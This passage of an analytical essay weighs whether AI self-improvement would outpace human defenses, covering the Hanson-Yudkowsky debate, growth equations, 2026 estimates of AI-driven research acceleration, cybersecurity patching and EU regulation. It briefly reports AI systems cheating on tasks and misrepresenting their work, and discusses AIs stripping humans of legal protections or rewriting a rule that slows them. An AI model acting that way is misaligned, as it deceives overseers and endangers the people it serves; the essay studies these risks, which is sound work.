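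Hanson used "content" to mean a mind's many small parts, including facts, skills and habits of attention, and "architecture" to mean its overall design. If AI improves mainly by adding content, many companies can contribute and none is likely to race far ahead, but if a few discoveries about architecture matter most, the project that makes them might. Hanson calculated that twenty such discoveries, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times more effective, which he considered nowhere near enough to take over the world. He asked what evidence there was that many such discoveries would come in quick succession. Yudkowsky thought intelligence consisted mostly of architecture, and that a well-designed system could learn the content for itself.

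Later AI doesn't fit either view neatly. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, but developers have come much closer to that approach than to extending Cyc. Much of that data is still text that people wrote, so these systems do rely on the inherited human content that Hanson thought they would need. Many companies have also built similar systems, which fits his expectation of shared designs better than Yudkowsky's picture of incompatible ones.

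For people relying on defense, Yudkowsky's most important reply was that a global takeoff, not just a local one, could leave every human behind. Even if AIs shared every improvement with each other, nobody could install those improvements in a human brain. He compared people in such an economy to a country that cannot adopt any new technology and in which nobody can invest.

### Law and property in place of merger

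Hanson's 2008 article predicted wages would fall so far that "most humans could not live on them," according to a reader who quoted it on Overcoming Bias. People would need property instead, and Hanson thought even a tiny share of such a rich economy would be plenty to live on. If the economy doubled every month and an investment kept pace with it, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. People with nothing to invest would need charity or a government that shared the gains.

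The machines would have to respect this property. Hanson argued in *Wrapping Up* that they would, because they would use the same laws to keep peace among themselves. Robbing or killing humans would weaken the laws that protected the machines from one another. Yudkowsky thought AIs could easily agree to leave humans out of these protections, since humans would be slow, defenseless and no longer useful. Shulman added that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved the robbery and murder of an unusually prosperous minority.

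Hanson is right that a group has good reasons to preserve laws it depends on. But Shulman's examples are strong evidence that people can take away one group's rights without making everyone else's property worthless. AIs might find it even easier to single out humans, because they could immediately tell humans from machines.

Hanson relied on liability to deal with harm caused by accident or bad design. He compared AI developers to owners of pit bulls, who should be able to pay if their dogs hurt the neighbors. Developers would have to buy insurance or show that they could pay for plausible damage. They and their insurers would test for dangers and slow development when necessary. Liability gives a company a better reason to look for hidden dangers than Kurzweil's market test, in which customers reject products they dislike. But no insurer could pay for the loss of human control over the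 world, and lawsuits wouldn't deter anyone who expects the courts to have no power over them.

More and Kurzweil hoped to protect people by making them part of the most capable minds. In Hanson's picture, people could remain ordinary humans and live as owners under laws that more capable minds had reasons to keep. They would need to own something before the transition, and their legal rights would have to survive it, but they would not need brain implants that improved as fast as AI, or even to understand most of what was happening. Human judges and legislators would be too slow to run such an economy, so machines would have to do much of the governing, and people's safety would depend on institutions they no longer controlled.

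Hanson's case therefore supported only part of the defense-first reply. Kurzweil had hoped that many competing projects would keep any one AI from dominating, and Hanson gave better reasons to expect this than Kurzweil had. But Kurzweil and More also relied on people adapting at each stage, and under Hanson's growth forecast, people would have very little time to do so.

### How the debate ended

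On December 10, in *What Core Argument?*, Hanson complained that he still could not find much of an argument for a sudden local takeoff. He estimated that an AI would need about sixty doublings to go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. To do this in a week, it would have to double every three hours. He wrote that almost no AI researchers or growth economists expected anything like this.

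Yudkowsky disputed the description. He imagined people spending some years bringing an AI to a critical point, after which it would improve between a hundred and a million times before it developed nanotechnology. The next day, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he added that his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years rather than a week. He suggested that the difference was small for a computer because, by his calculation, a fast processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and 10^17 in two years, both enormous numbers.

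A two-year takeoff would give people far more time to respond than a one-week takeoff. Hanson pointed out that if a two-year takeoff became visible halfway through, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult "but hardly unheard-of." The outcome of a two-year takeoff could therefore depend less on how fast the AI improved than on how soon anyone outside the project found out about it.

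Neither persuaded the other about locality, and Yudkowsky had already written that both felt "burned" by the conversation. Hanson still approved of Yudkowsky working on the problem. When Yudkowsky asked what he would do with unlimited power, Hanson said he would take it if he thought he would use it better than whoever would otherwise get it, and would then ask for advice and think very carefully before doing anything.

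They debated again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued that the human brain could not be that complicated, since evolution had built the body with only about 30,000 genes. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights into intelligence, not a hundred or a thousand. Hanson doubted that design insights would add up to enough, and compared an AI that starts with a better design to a new city in the desert. The city might have better roads and pipes than New York, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes mostly from the people and businesses already in it. Yudkowsky replied that people have only ever competed with others who have essentially the same brain design. If so, comparing people with one another cannot show how much a better design would help. Hanson's analogy works well for a mind that needs a great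 deal of accumulated knowledge, but it is weaker if a machine can easily copy that knowledge, since a new city cannot copy New York's residents.

Hanson told the audience there was "a chance he's right" and that somebody should work on it, but he still thought the chance was small. He wrote about the debate again in 2014, and in 2016 he published *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he still summarized human history as three periods of exponential growth.

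*Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list on his university's website, includes an August 2023 interview titled "AIs will be our kids, not our killers." The comparison fits his writing from 2008, when he expected the values of future minds to keep changing as human values always had. Yudkowsky asked him then whether any such change would strike him as a disaster. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. People who think of AIs as their children may accept being overtaken by them, but More and Kurzweil had promised that people would not be left behind.

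## Whether each gain in intelligence speeds up the next

Hanson and Yudkowsky ended their debate without agreeing on how much an AI's improvements would help it find further ones. The defense-first reply to Joy depends heavily on the answer. If each gain makes the next one come sooner, defenders who respond fast enough today will eventually be too slow. If gains come at a steady rate, or get harder to find, people have at least as much time to respond to each one as they had for the last.

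### Kurzweil and Moravec's equations

Kurzweil had discussed this with Moravec in 1999, before he answered Joy. In a dialogue with More published in 2002, Kurzweil set out the equations he and Moravec had used. *W* stands for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *V* for the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil assumed that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so d*W*/d*t* = *V*, leaving out constants. The outcome then depends on how much computing power a given amount of knowledge produces.

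Kurzweil began with *V* = *W*. Knowledge then grows exponentially, and each doubling takes as long as the one before.

Moravec thought this was too pessimistic, because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. One might give the same result with half the computation, another might get twice the computation from the same circuits, and a third might fit twice as many circuits into the same space. Together they would make a computer eight times as powerful. If all new knowledge worked like this, computing power would become infinite within a finite time. But Moravec granted that new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and they agreed that the truth lay somewhere in between.

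They then looked for the weakest assumption that still leads to infinity. *V* = *W*² is enough, and Kurzweil noticed an ordinary way to get it. If knowledge makes each computer more powerful and also increases the number of computers people pay for, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. The table starts both cases at *W* = 1. (Kurzweil's own version of the squared case adds a constant, which changes the date but not the outcome.)

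| Time | Knowledge if *V* = *W* | Knowledge if *V* = *W*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | Infinite |

The curves are almost identical at first, so early measurements would not show which one the world was following. When *V* = *W*, knowledge doubles every 0.69 units of time. When *V* = *W*², the first doubling takes 0.5 units, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

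Any power above 1 eventually makes knowledge infinite, at *t* = 10 with *V* = *W*^1.1 and at *t* = 100 with *V* = *W*^1.01. Kurzweil concluded that whether the Singularity is a "wall" of infinite change or a very fast "surge" depends on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions."

This is a serious admission from Kurzweil, who counted on people adapting in stages. His timetable, including the years of consolidation he expected after 2029, requires a surge. He reasonably assumed that the formulas would stop applying just before they reached infinity, since nothing in a finite world can grow forever. But growth can stop short of infinity and still be too fast to follow. If *V* = *W*² held until knowledge reached 1,000 and then failed, the rise from 1 to 10 would take 0.9 units of time, and the rise from 10 to 1,000 only about 0.1.

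### The return on research

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the main issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking an AI gets back when it uses its thinking to improve its thinking. He proposed that each side write down the curve it expected and say which historical evidence, such as the evolution of human brains or the progress of chess programs, would rule that curve out. This improved on his 2008 predictions, which were only qualitative. But he had no direct evidence about AI doing AI research, because in 2013 AI did almost none.

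Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson proposed a way to measure this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). They assumed that AI does all the research on AI software while the supply of computers stays fixed. Their parameter *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Better software lets the same computers run more or better automated researchers, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the first effect outweighs the second and progress speeds up. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and below 1 it slows down. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a middle estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

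*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from historical data on three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9. But two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7, so the data favor acceleration (*r* above 1) but don't establish it.

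Chan and colleagues show what such numbers imply with the equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*)*E*^*λ*, again leaving out a constant. *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is research effort. *λ* describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress, *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* is *λ*/*β*. With full automation, *E* is proportional to *A*. Averaging the three subfields gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so software improves at a rate proportional to *A*^1.39. This is between Kurzweil's *W* and *W*², a range in which growth reaches infinity if nothing interrupts it.

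They use an estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months. By their figures, each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before it. The table compares this case with two others that are not theirs, over nine doublings, or a 512-fold improvement.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|
| Takes 24 percent less time | About 17 months |
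| Takes the same time | About 3.4 years |
| Takes 31 percent more time | About 12.5 years |

After the 17 months, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. A government that needs two years to pass a law would finish after the whole episode had ended in the top row, but with years to spare in the bottom row. All three cases start at the same speed, and each could result from values of *r* within Ho and Whitfill's intervals.

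The value of *λ*, 1.40, is also suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than twice as fast. Economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. If *λ* is really 1 and *r* stays the same, a tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. The change is modest, but it shows that the data do not determine the dates very precisely.

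Chan and colleagues point to a larger problem with the historical estimates, which come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have needed more computers, which would make *r* too high for a world in which only the software improves. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make *r* too low.

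### The time between generations

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI could use every discovery immediately. But developers must train or modify a model before it can help with the next round of research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round the generation time. Generation time corresponds to the time between rounds in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor.

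Ord proves that if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Suppose *V* = *W*², but the AI can use its new knowledge only once every quarter of a unit of time. At *t* = 1, when the continuous version becomes infinite, *W* has reached only 3.7. By *t* = 2, however, it is about 3,200, while ordinary exponential growth would have reached 7.4. Growth stays finite, but it does not resemble the surge that Kurzweil had in mind.

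The minimum time for a round of improvement depends on what the AI is improving. Ord suggests that a round may take decades for a new way of making chips, months for a better way of training models, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. The quickest rounds change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects these improvements to run out soon unless the model itself also improves.

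Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while machines replaced people in each round, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. In that case, the acceleration would be temporary, and the growth rate reached by its end would matter most to defenders. That rate depends on generation times inside AI companies, which Ord suggests governments might require the companies to report.

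### Computing power as the limit

Automated researchers would also need computers to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power as current models. But a million researchers who have to wait for the same experiments might achieve little more than a thousand would.

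Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have tried to measure how far extra researchers can substitute for experiments, with inconclusive results. Their limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but an explosion remains possible if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Some small experiments already predict the results of large models well, though some methods help only at large scale.

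Other parts of the process could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, and that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028. Developers have partly avoided the shortage in mathematics and programming by letting models practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. This is harder in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment.

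Cunningham and colleagues show how a limit of this kind could produce a short burst of progress. Suppose training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that step to zero, training still needs half as much as before. Progress then stalls until someone improves the other step.

The bottleneck objection is therefore convincing against growth that accelerates forever, but it helps the defense-first reply only if the limits take effect early. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software needs to improve only about 360-fold for progress to become ten times as fast. If a shortage of computers began to matter only after a thousandfold improvement, it would come too late to help anyone who had counted on a slow takeoff.

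### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking what AI progress would have to look like now if it were already sustaining its own acceleration. They multiply three quantities:

- how much software improves when research effort increases
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software improves

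If the product is above 1, progress speeds up even without more people or computers.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many tests. They set the return on research at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of better software on capability at 6.5, based on how scores on the index relate to computing power. Each extra point on the index must then make AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive.

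To test whether each gain in intelligence speeds up the next, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, with its later model Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported that it made them four times as productive, a figure Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 percent per point, while 15 percent per point would have produced a more than ninefold gain.

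This is the most direct published test of the feedback, and it suggests that AI had not yet reached the threshold. But the result depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If their formula uses that estimate and research effort stays unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and 9 percent would be enough. The average may also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last nine points, the later models would just meet even the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

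They also warn that such acceleration could be narrow. AI might rapidly get better at programming, mathematics and the other skills that help improve it, while progress in messier work remained slow. People might then have more time to adapt to AI in most of the economy than in the laboratories that build it.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks on which it succeeds half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an update that METR released in January 2026, estimates that time horizons grow about tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months. METR updated its tests again in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues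 (2026) presented new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

A doubling time of 3.6 months shows that AI is improving very fast, but not that each improvement speeds up the next. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, growth would be exponential, as in Kurzweil's *V* = *W*. A shrinking doubling time would be better evidence of feedback, and METR had earlier estimated seven months. But the faster growth could have another cause. According to the post about the January update, it is linked to rising spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, and slower growth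 will return in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of computing power.

Ord adds that time horizons are a poor gauge of an intelligence explosion. A model with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

Forecasters have also revised their predictions quickly. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his forecast by a similar amount.

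Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many people shortened their forecasts of when machines will take over the programming in November, after METR published a study of AI research at Anthropic. These forecasts do not cover how fast research would accelerate afterward.

### Evidence of feedback inside Anthropic

That study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), comes closest to observing the feedback directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident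 that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

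If the estimate is right, AI is already speeding up its own development substantially, and those who expected it to remain a minor tool in that work were wrong. But a single doubling of the pace does not show that the pace will double again, because an assistant that made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving would have the same effect.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the study as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. He concluded that a moderate rise in capability can add a great deal of research labor. He also thought the study refuted the strongest versions of the bottleneck objection, because a shortage of computing power had not stopped progress from roughly doubling in speed. He still found it plausible that shortages would begin somewhat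 later, which he had always considered more likely and which the study could not test.

### What the models still do badly

Estimates of *r* describe what happens after full automation, which had not arrived by late 2026. Chan and colleagues write that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that success on benchmarks does not always make people more productive in real work. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

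METR found that models were also weak at tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results measure how good the models are at one moment, so they are weak evidence about either speed or feedback. A model can fall short of a good employee and still save that employee half a day. But if people still have to choose which experiments to run, their judgment could become the bottleneck, and faster programming would not remove it. Models may also do better at improving a training program, where they can measure the result, than at designing tests or judging arguments.

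For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in 5.

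Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Interviewees at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers had watched progress more closely, but some interviewees noted that companies have investors to impress. The sample cannot show what AI researchers in general believe, because Field and colleagues did not choose people at random and only 25 of the 182 they invited took part. The interviews also took place about a year before METR's study of Anthropic. They are most useful for identifying what the two sides would have to measure to settle their disagreement.

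### An experiment that could settle it

The missing quantity is how much more research people and machines get done when the AI improves slightly and everything else stays the same. Historical data cannot isolate this effect, because models have improved while computing power and research staff have grown. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomized trials that give better models or more computing power to participants chosen at random.

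A company could divide its research teams into four groups. Two would use its newest model and two an older one, and within each pair, one group would have twice as much computing power for experiments. After several months, the company would compare how much each group had improved training efficiency. If the newer model helped only with the extra computing power, experiments would be the bottleneck. If it helped about equally with or without the extra computing power, the objection would be much weaker.

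The models should be several points apart on the capability index, because the effect of one point would be hard to detect. With a gap of five points, a gain of 15 percent per point would make the teams with the newer model about twice as productive, while 9 percent would make them about 1.5 times as productive. A trial with enough teams could distinguish the two rates. But running it would set a company back, because it would have to keep its best model from some of its own researchers while competing with rivals. Cunningham and colleagues suggest easier substitutes, such as asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both, though managers may be as bad at judging this as engineers are at judging their own productivity.

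Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. These reports would improve estimates of *r* without a trial. They also suggest possible limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Such a limit would create the slow takeoff that Kurzweil and More had expected without one.

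Researchers would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models and record how long each generation took. Ord points out that the strength of the feedback today cannot prove or rule out an explosion, because it may change as AI improves. If the gain per point kept rising while the generation time kept falling, Yudkowsky's prediction would look much stronger. If the gain per point leveled off or fell below the threshold, Kurzweil's surge would look more likely, though a surge with a doubling time of a few months might still be too fast for people to adapt.

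## Whether people and institutions could keep pace

A doubling time of a few months is too fast for people only if they take longer than that to respond. Max More doubted in 2002 that organizations could change quickly, and much of what happened in 2026 supports him.

### Why practice lags behind technology

In his dialogue with Kurzweil, More complained that forecasts of the Singularity tended to look only at the technology. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly rose in the mid-1990s, when companies finally reorganized their work around computers. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had also taken decades to have widespread effects. More, who advised businesses on change, had often seen customer-management software projects fail because companies kept their old procedures and staff incentives, even though the software worked. He called psychological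 and cultural obstacles "future shock absorbers" and could not say whether they would delay the transition by two years or by twenty.

Kurzweil replied that people were also adopting technologies faster. He cited a chart showing how long various inventions took to reach a quarter of the American population. He conceded that some things improved more slowly than computers. By his estimate, software developers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every year.

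The chart doesn't refute More's argument, because people can own a technology long before they use it well. A company might buy an AI system in a week but need years to change who approves what. Kurzweil's software figures even support More's claim that the slower parts would hold back the faster ones. The figures imply that over twelve years, computers become 4,096 times as powerful while programmers become only four times as productive.

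But Max More also expected these constraints to stop slowing progress near the end. Once people understood and could modify their own thinking, practice would catch up with technology. He suggested that Kurzweil's equations might therefore overstate progress early on and understate it in the last stages. If so, decades of slow adoption are little evidence that the final stage will be slow.

### Who waits and who doesn't

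Slow adoption of AI delays the harm it can do. It also delays defenses and oversight. A hospital that takes five years to start using AI avoids the AI's mistakes during that time, but it has to protect its old computers from attackers who adopted AI much sooner.

AI companies adopt AI with little delay. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. More's shock absorbers may protect a hospital or a bank for years, but they have done little to slow the work that could set off an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues also worry that as people do less of this work, they will lose the opportunity and expertise to find problems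 in it.

Whether defenders can match that pace may depend on how much of their work is physical. Chan and colleagues think that in computer security, attack and defense could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

### Brain implants and the prospects for merger

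Merging with AI depends on brain-computer interfaces, which so far mostly restore lost abilities. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in January 2026 that 21 people were in its trials, up from 12 the previous September. Its users are mainly people with paralysis, who control a computer by thinking about moving. In 2024, the company reported that its first user could select targets on a screen at about 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. The same year, researchers at the University of California, Davis, described an implant that turned a paralyzed man's attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute, with 97 percent accuracy.

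Communicating at 32 words a minute helps a great deal if someone can't otherwise make himself understood. But a healthy person would gain almost nothing from either device, since a hand and a voice already work at least as well. A language model can write 50 words a second, or 3,000 a minute, which is nearly a hundred times the rate at Davis, and a company can run thousands of copies.

Faster implants would not close this gap, because these devices carry a person's decisions out of the brain but don't help the person make them. Other experimental implants can send simple sensations such as touch into the brain, but none adds anything like the reasoning ability that Kurzweil expects people to gain. The number of Neuralink users nearly doubled in about four months, roughly as fast as METR's time horizons were doubling, but giving the same implant to twice as many people doesn't bring any of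 them closer to parity with AI.

Kurzweil expects the necessary connections in the 2030s, so their absence in 2026 doesn't refute his forecast. But it means people will have to deal with very capable AI for some years without them.

One way around this would be to make the AI wait for people to catch up. *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (Cortese, 2014), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, treated rough equality between people and self-improving AI as a design goal. The AI would improve itself in steps. At each step, it would design a test to compare its intelligence with that of humans, then find a way to raise human intelligence to the same level before taking the next step. Everyone might become superintelligent by today's standards while remaining roughly equal to one another.

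Cortese saw this as an alternative to giving an AI permanent good values, which he doubted would survive repeated self-modification. But the rule that the AI must wait for people would have to survive self-modification too. An AI that can rewrite its other aims might also rewrite that rule, especially since the rule slows it down.

He also admitted that an AI can change its own software much faster than people can alter their neurons. Changing a brain too quickly might break the person's continuity with their earlier self. Cortese suggested that people could escape these limits by gradually replacing their brains with software, but this requires brain emulation, which Yudkowsky expected to be harder to build than AI.

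Even if the rule worked, an AI that followed it would fall far behind one that didn't. If each human upgrade took five years to win approval, which was Kurzweil's lower figure for new health technologies, a rival AI that kept doubling every 3.6 months would double about 17 times before the next upgrade. Cortese's design is therefore safe only if every developer adopts it, which would make it a worldwide speed limit on AI. He also considered international regulation, but thought it would work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons because a developer who succeeded might be powerful enough to ignore the penalties.

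### Software flaws, found and fixed

Kurzweil built his case for defense on computer viruses, so defenders ought to do best in software. They can use the same AI as the attackers and send a repair anywhere in seconds. AI has made it easier to find flaws that could let attackers in. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 newly published flaws by November 9, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025.

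Fixing them is slower. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in important software. (Open-source software is code that anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.) Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source projects. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger as of November 2:

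| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Duplicate or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| **Total in the ledger** | **7,349** |

Anthropic says it has found 37,966 possible flaws, most of which it has not yet made public. Between early September and early November, it added 11,813 to that total and marked only 15 more as fixed. At that rate, maintainers would need almost fifty years to fix the flaws they already know about.

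The ledger probably undercounts the fixes, though. Anthropic updates it rarely and in bulk. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard when the ledger listed 202. But even if the true number were ten times the ledger's 217, fewer than half of the flaws Anthropic has reported would be fixed.

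The main shortage is people to check what the AI finds. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000, and it described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity." It has since passed more of the checking to maintainers, sending nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who asked for everything. The results can be poor. Of 34 published reports about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, its maintainers rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine. A new tool had sped up one part of the work, but the rest of the process had not changed to fit it, much as Max More described in 2002.

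Unfixed flaws are also not always dangerous. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. Organizations with paid staff have sped up their patching considerably. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes an official who said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

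### Attacks that good practice would stop

For most of 2026, defenders seemed to be coping. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record numbers of patches and no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap open models that anyone can download with software that security testers had developed to probe their clients' systems.

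The AI-driven attacks that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen exploited no new weaknesses. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency said established good practice would prevent nearly all of them. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

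Nobody had to invent anything to stop these attacks, which supports Kurzweil's claim that defenses can work but also suggests that people are slow to install them. An organization might once have left a password key exposed for years without anyone noticing, but the NCSC says an attacker's AI can now find it in minutes. The response lag in software therefore includes the time organizations spend putting off work they already know how to do.

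Defenders may also be slower to hand that work to AI. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, wrote in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. He cited a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are technical, while defenders' problems are political. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can usually try again, but a defender whose AI shuts down the wrong server may halt a hospital or a payroll. Human capacity is short here too. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) describes a report that some firms could not keep up with the rise in attacks, though others disagreed.

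The NCSC's reassurance applied to the tools criminals were using in November, and the best models could already do more. Two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the designers had planted no flaw for them to find. On December 1, the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability," according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The agency urged organizations to patch within hours. Moody's, the credit-rating company, had found in October that flaws under active attack typically take three months to patch. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that holds, by roughly the spring of 2027 attackers will be able to download a model as capable as the two that solved the test.

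### Sixteen months in European law

The European Union's AI Act is probably the most ambitious attempt so far to govern AI by law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2026, an amendment delayed them to December 2027, and delayed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards before they could comply, and the standards were late.

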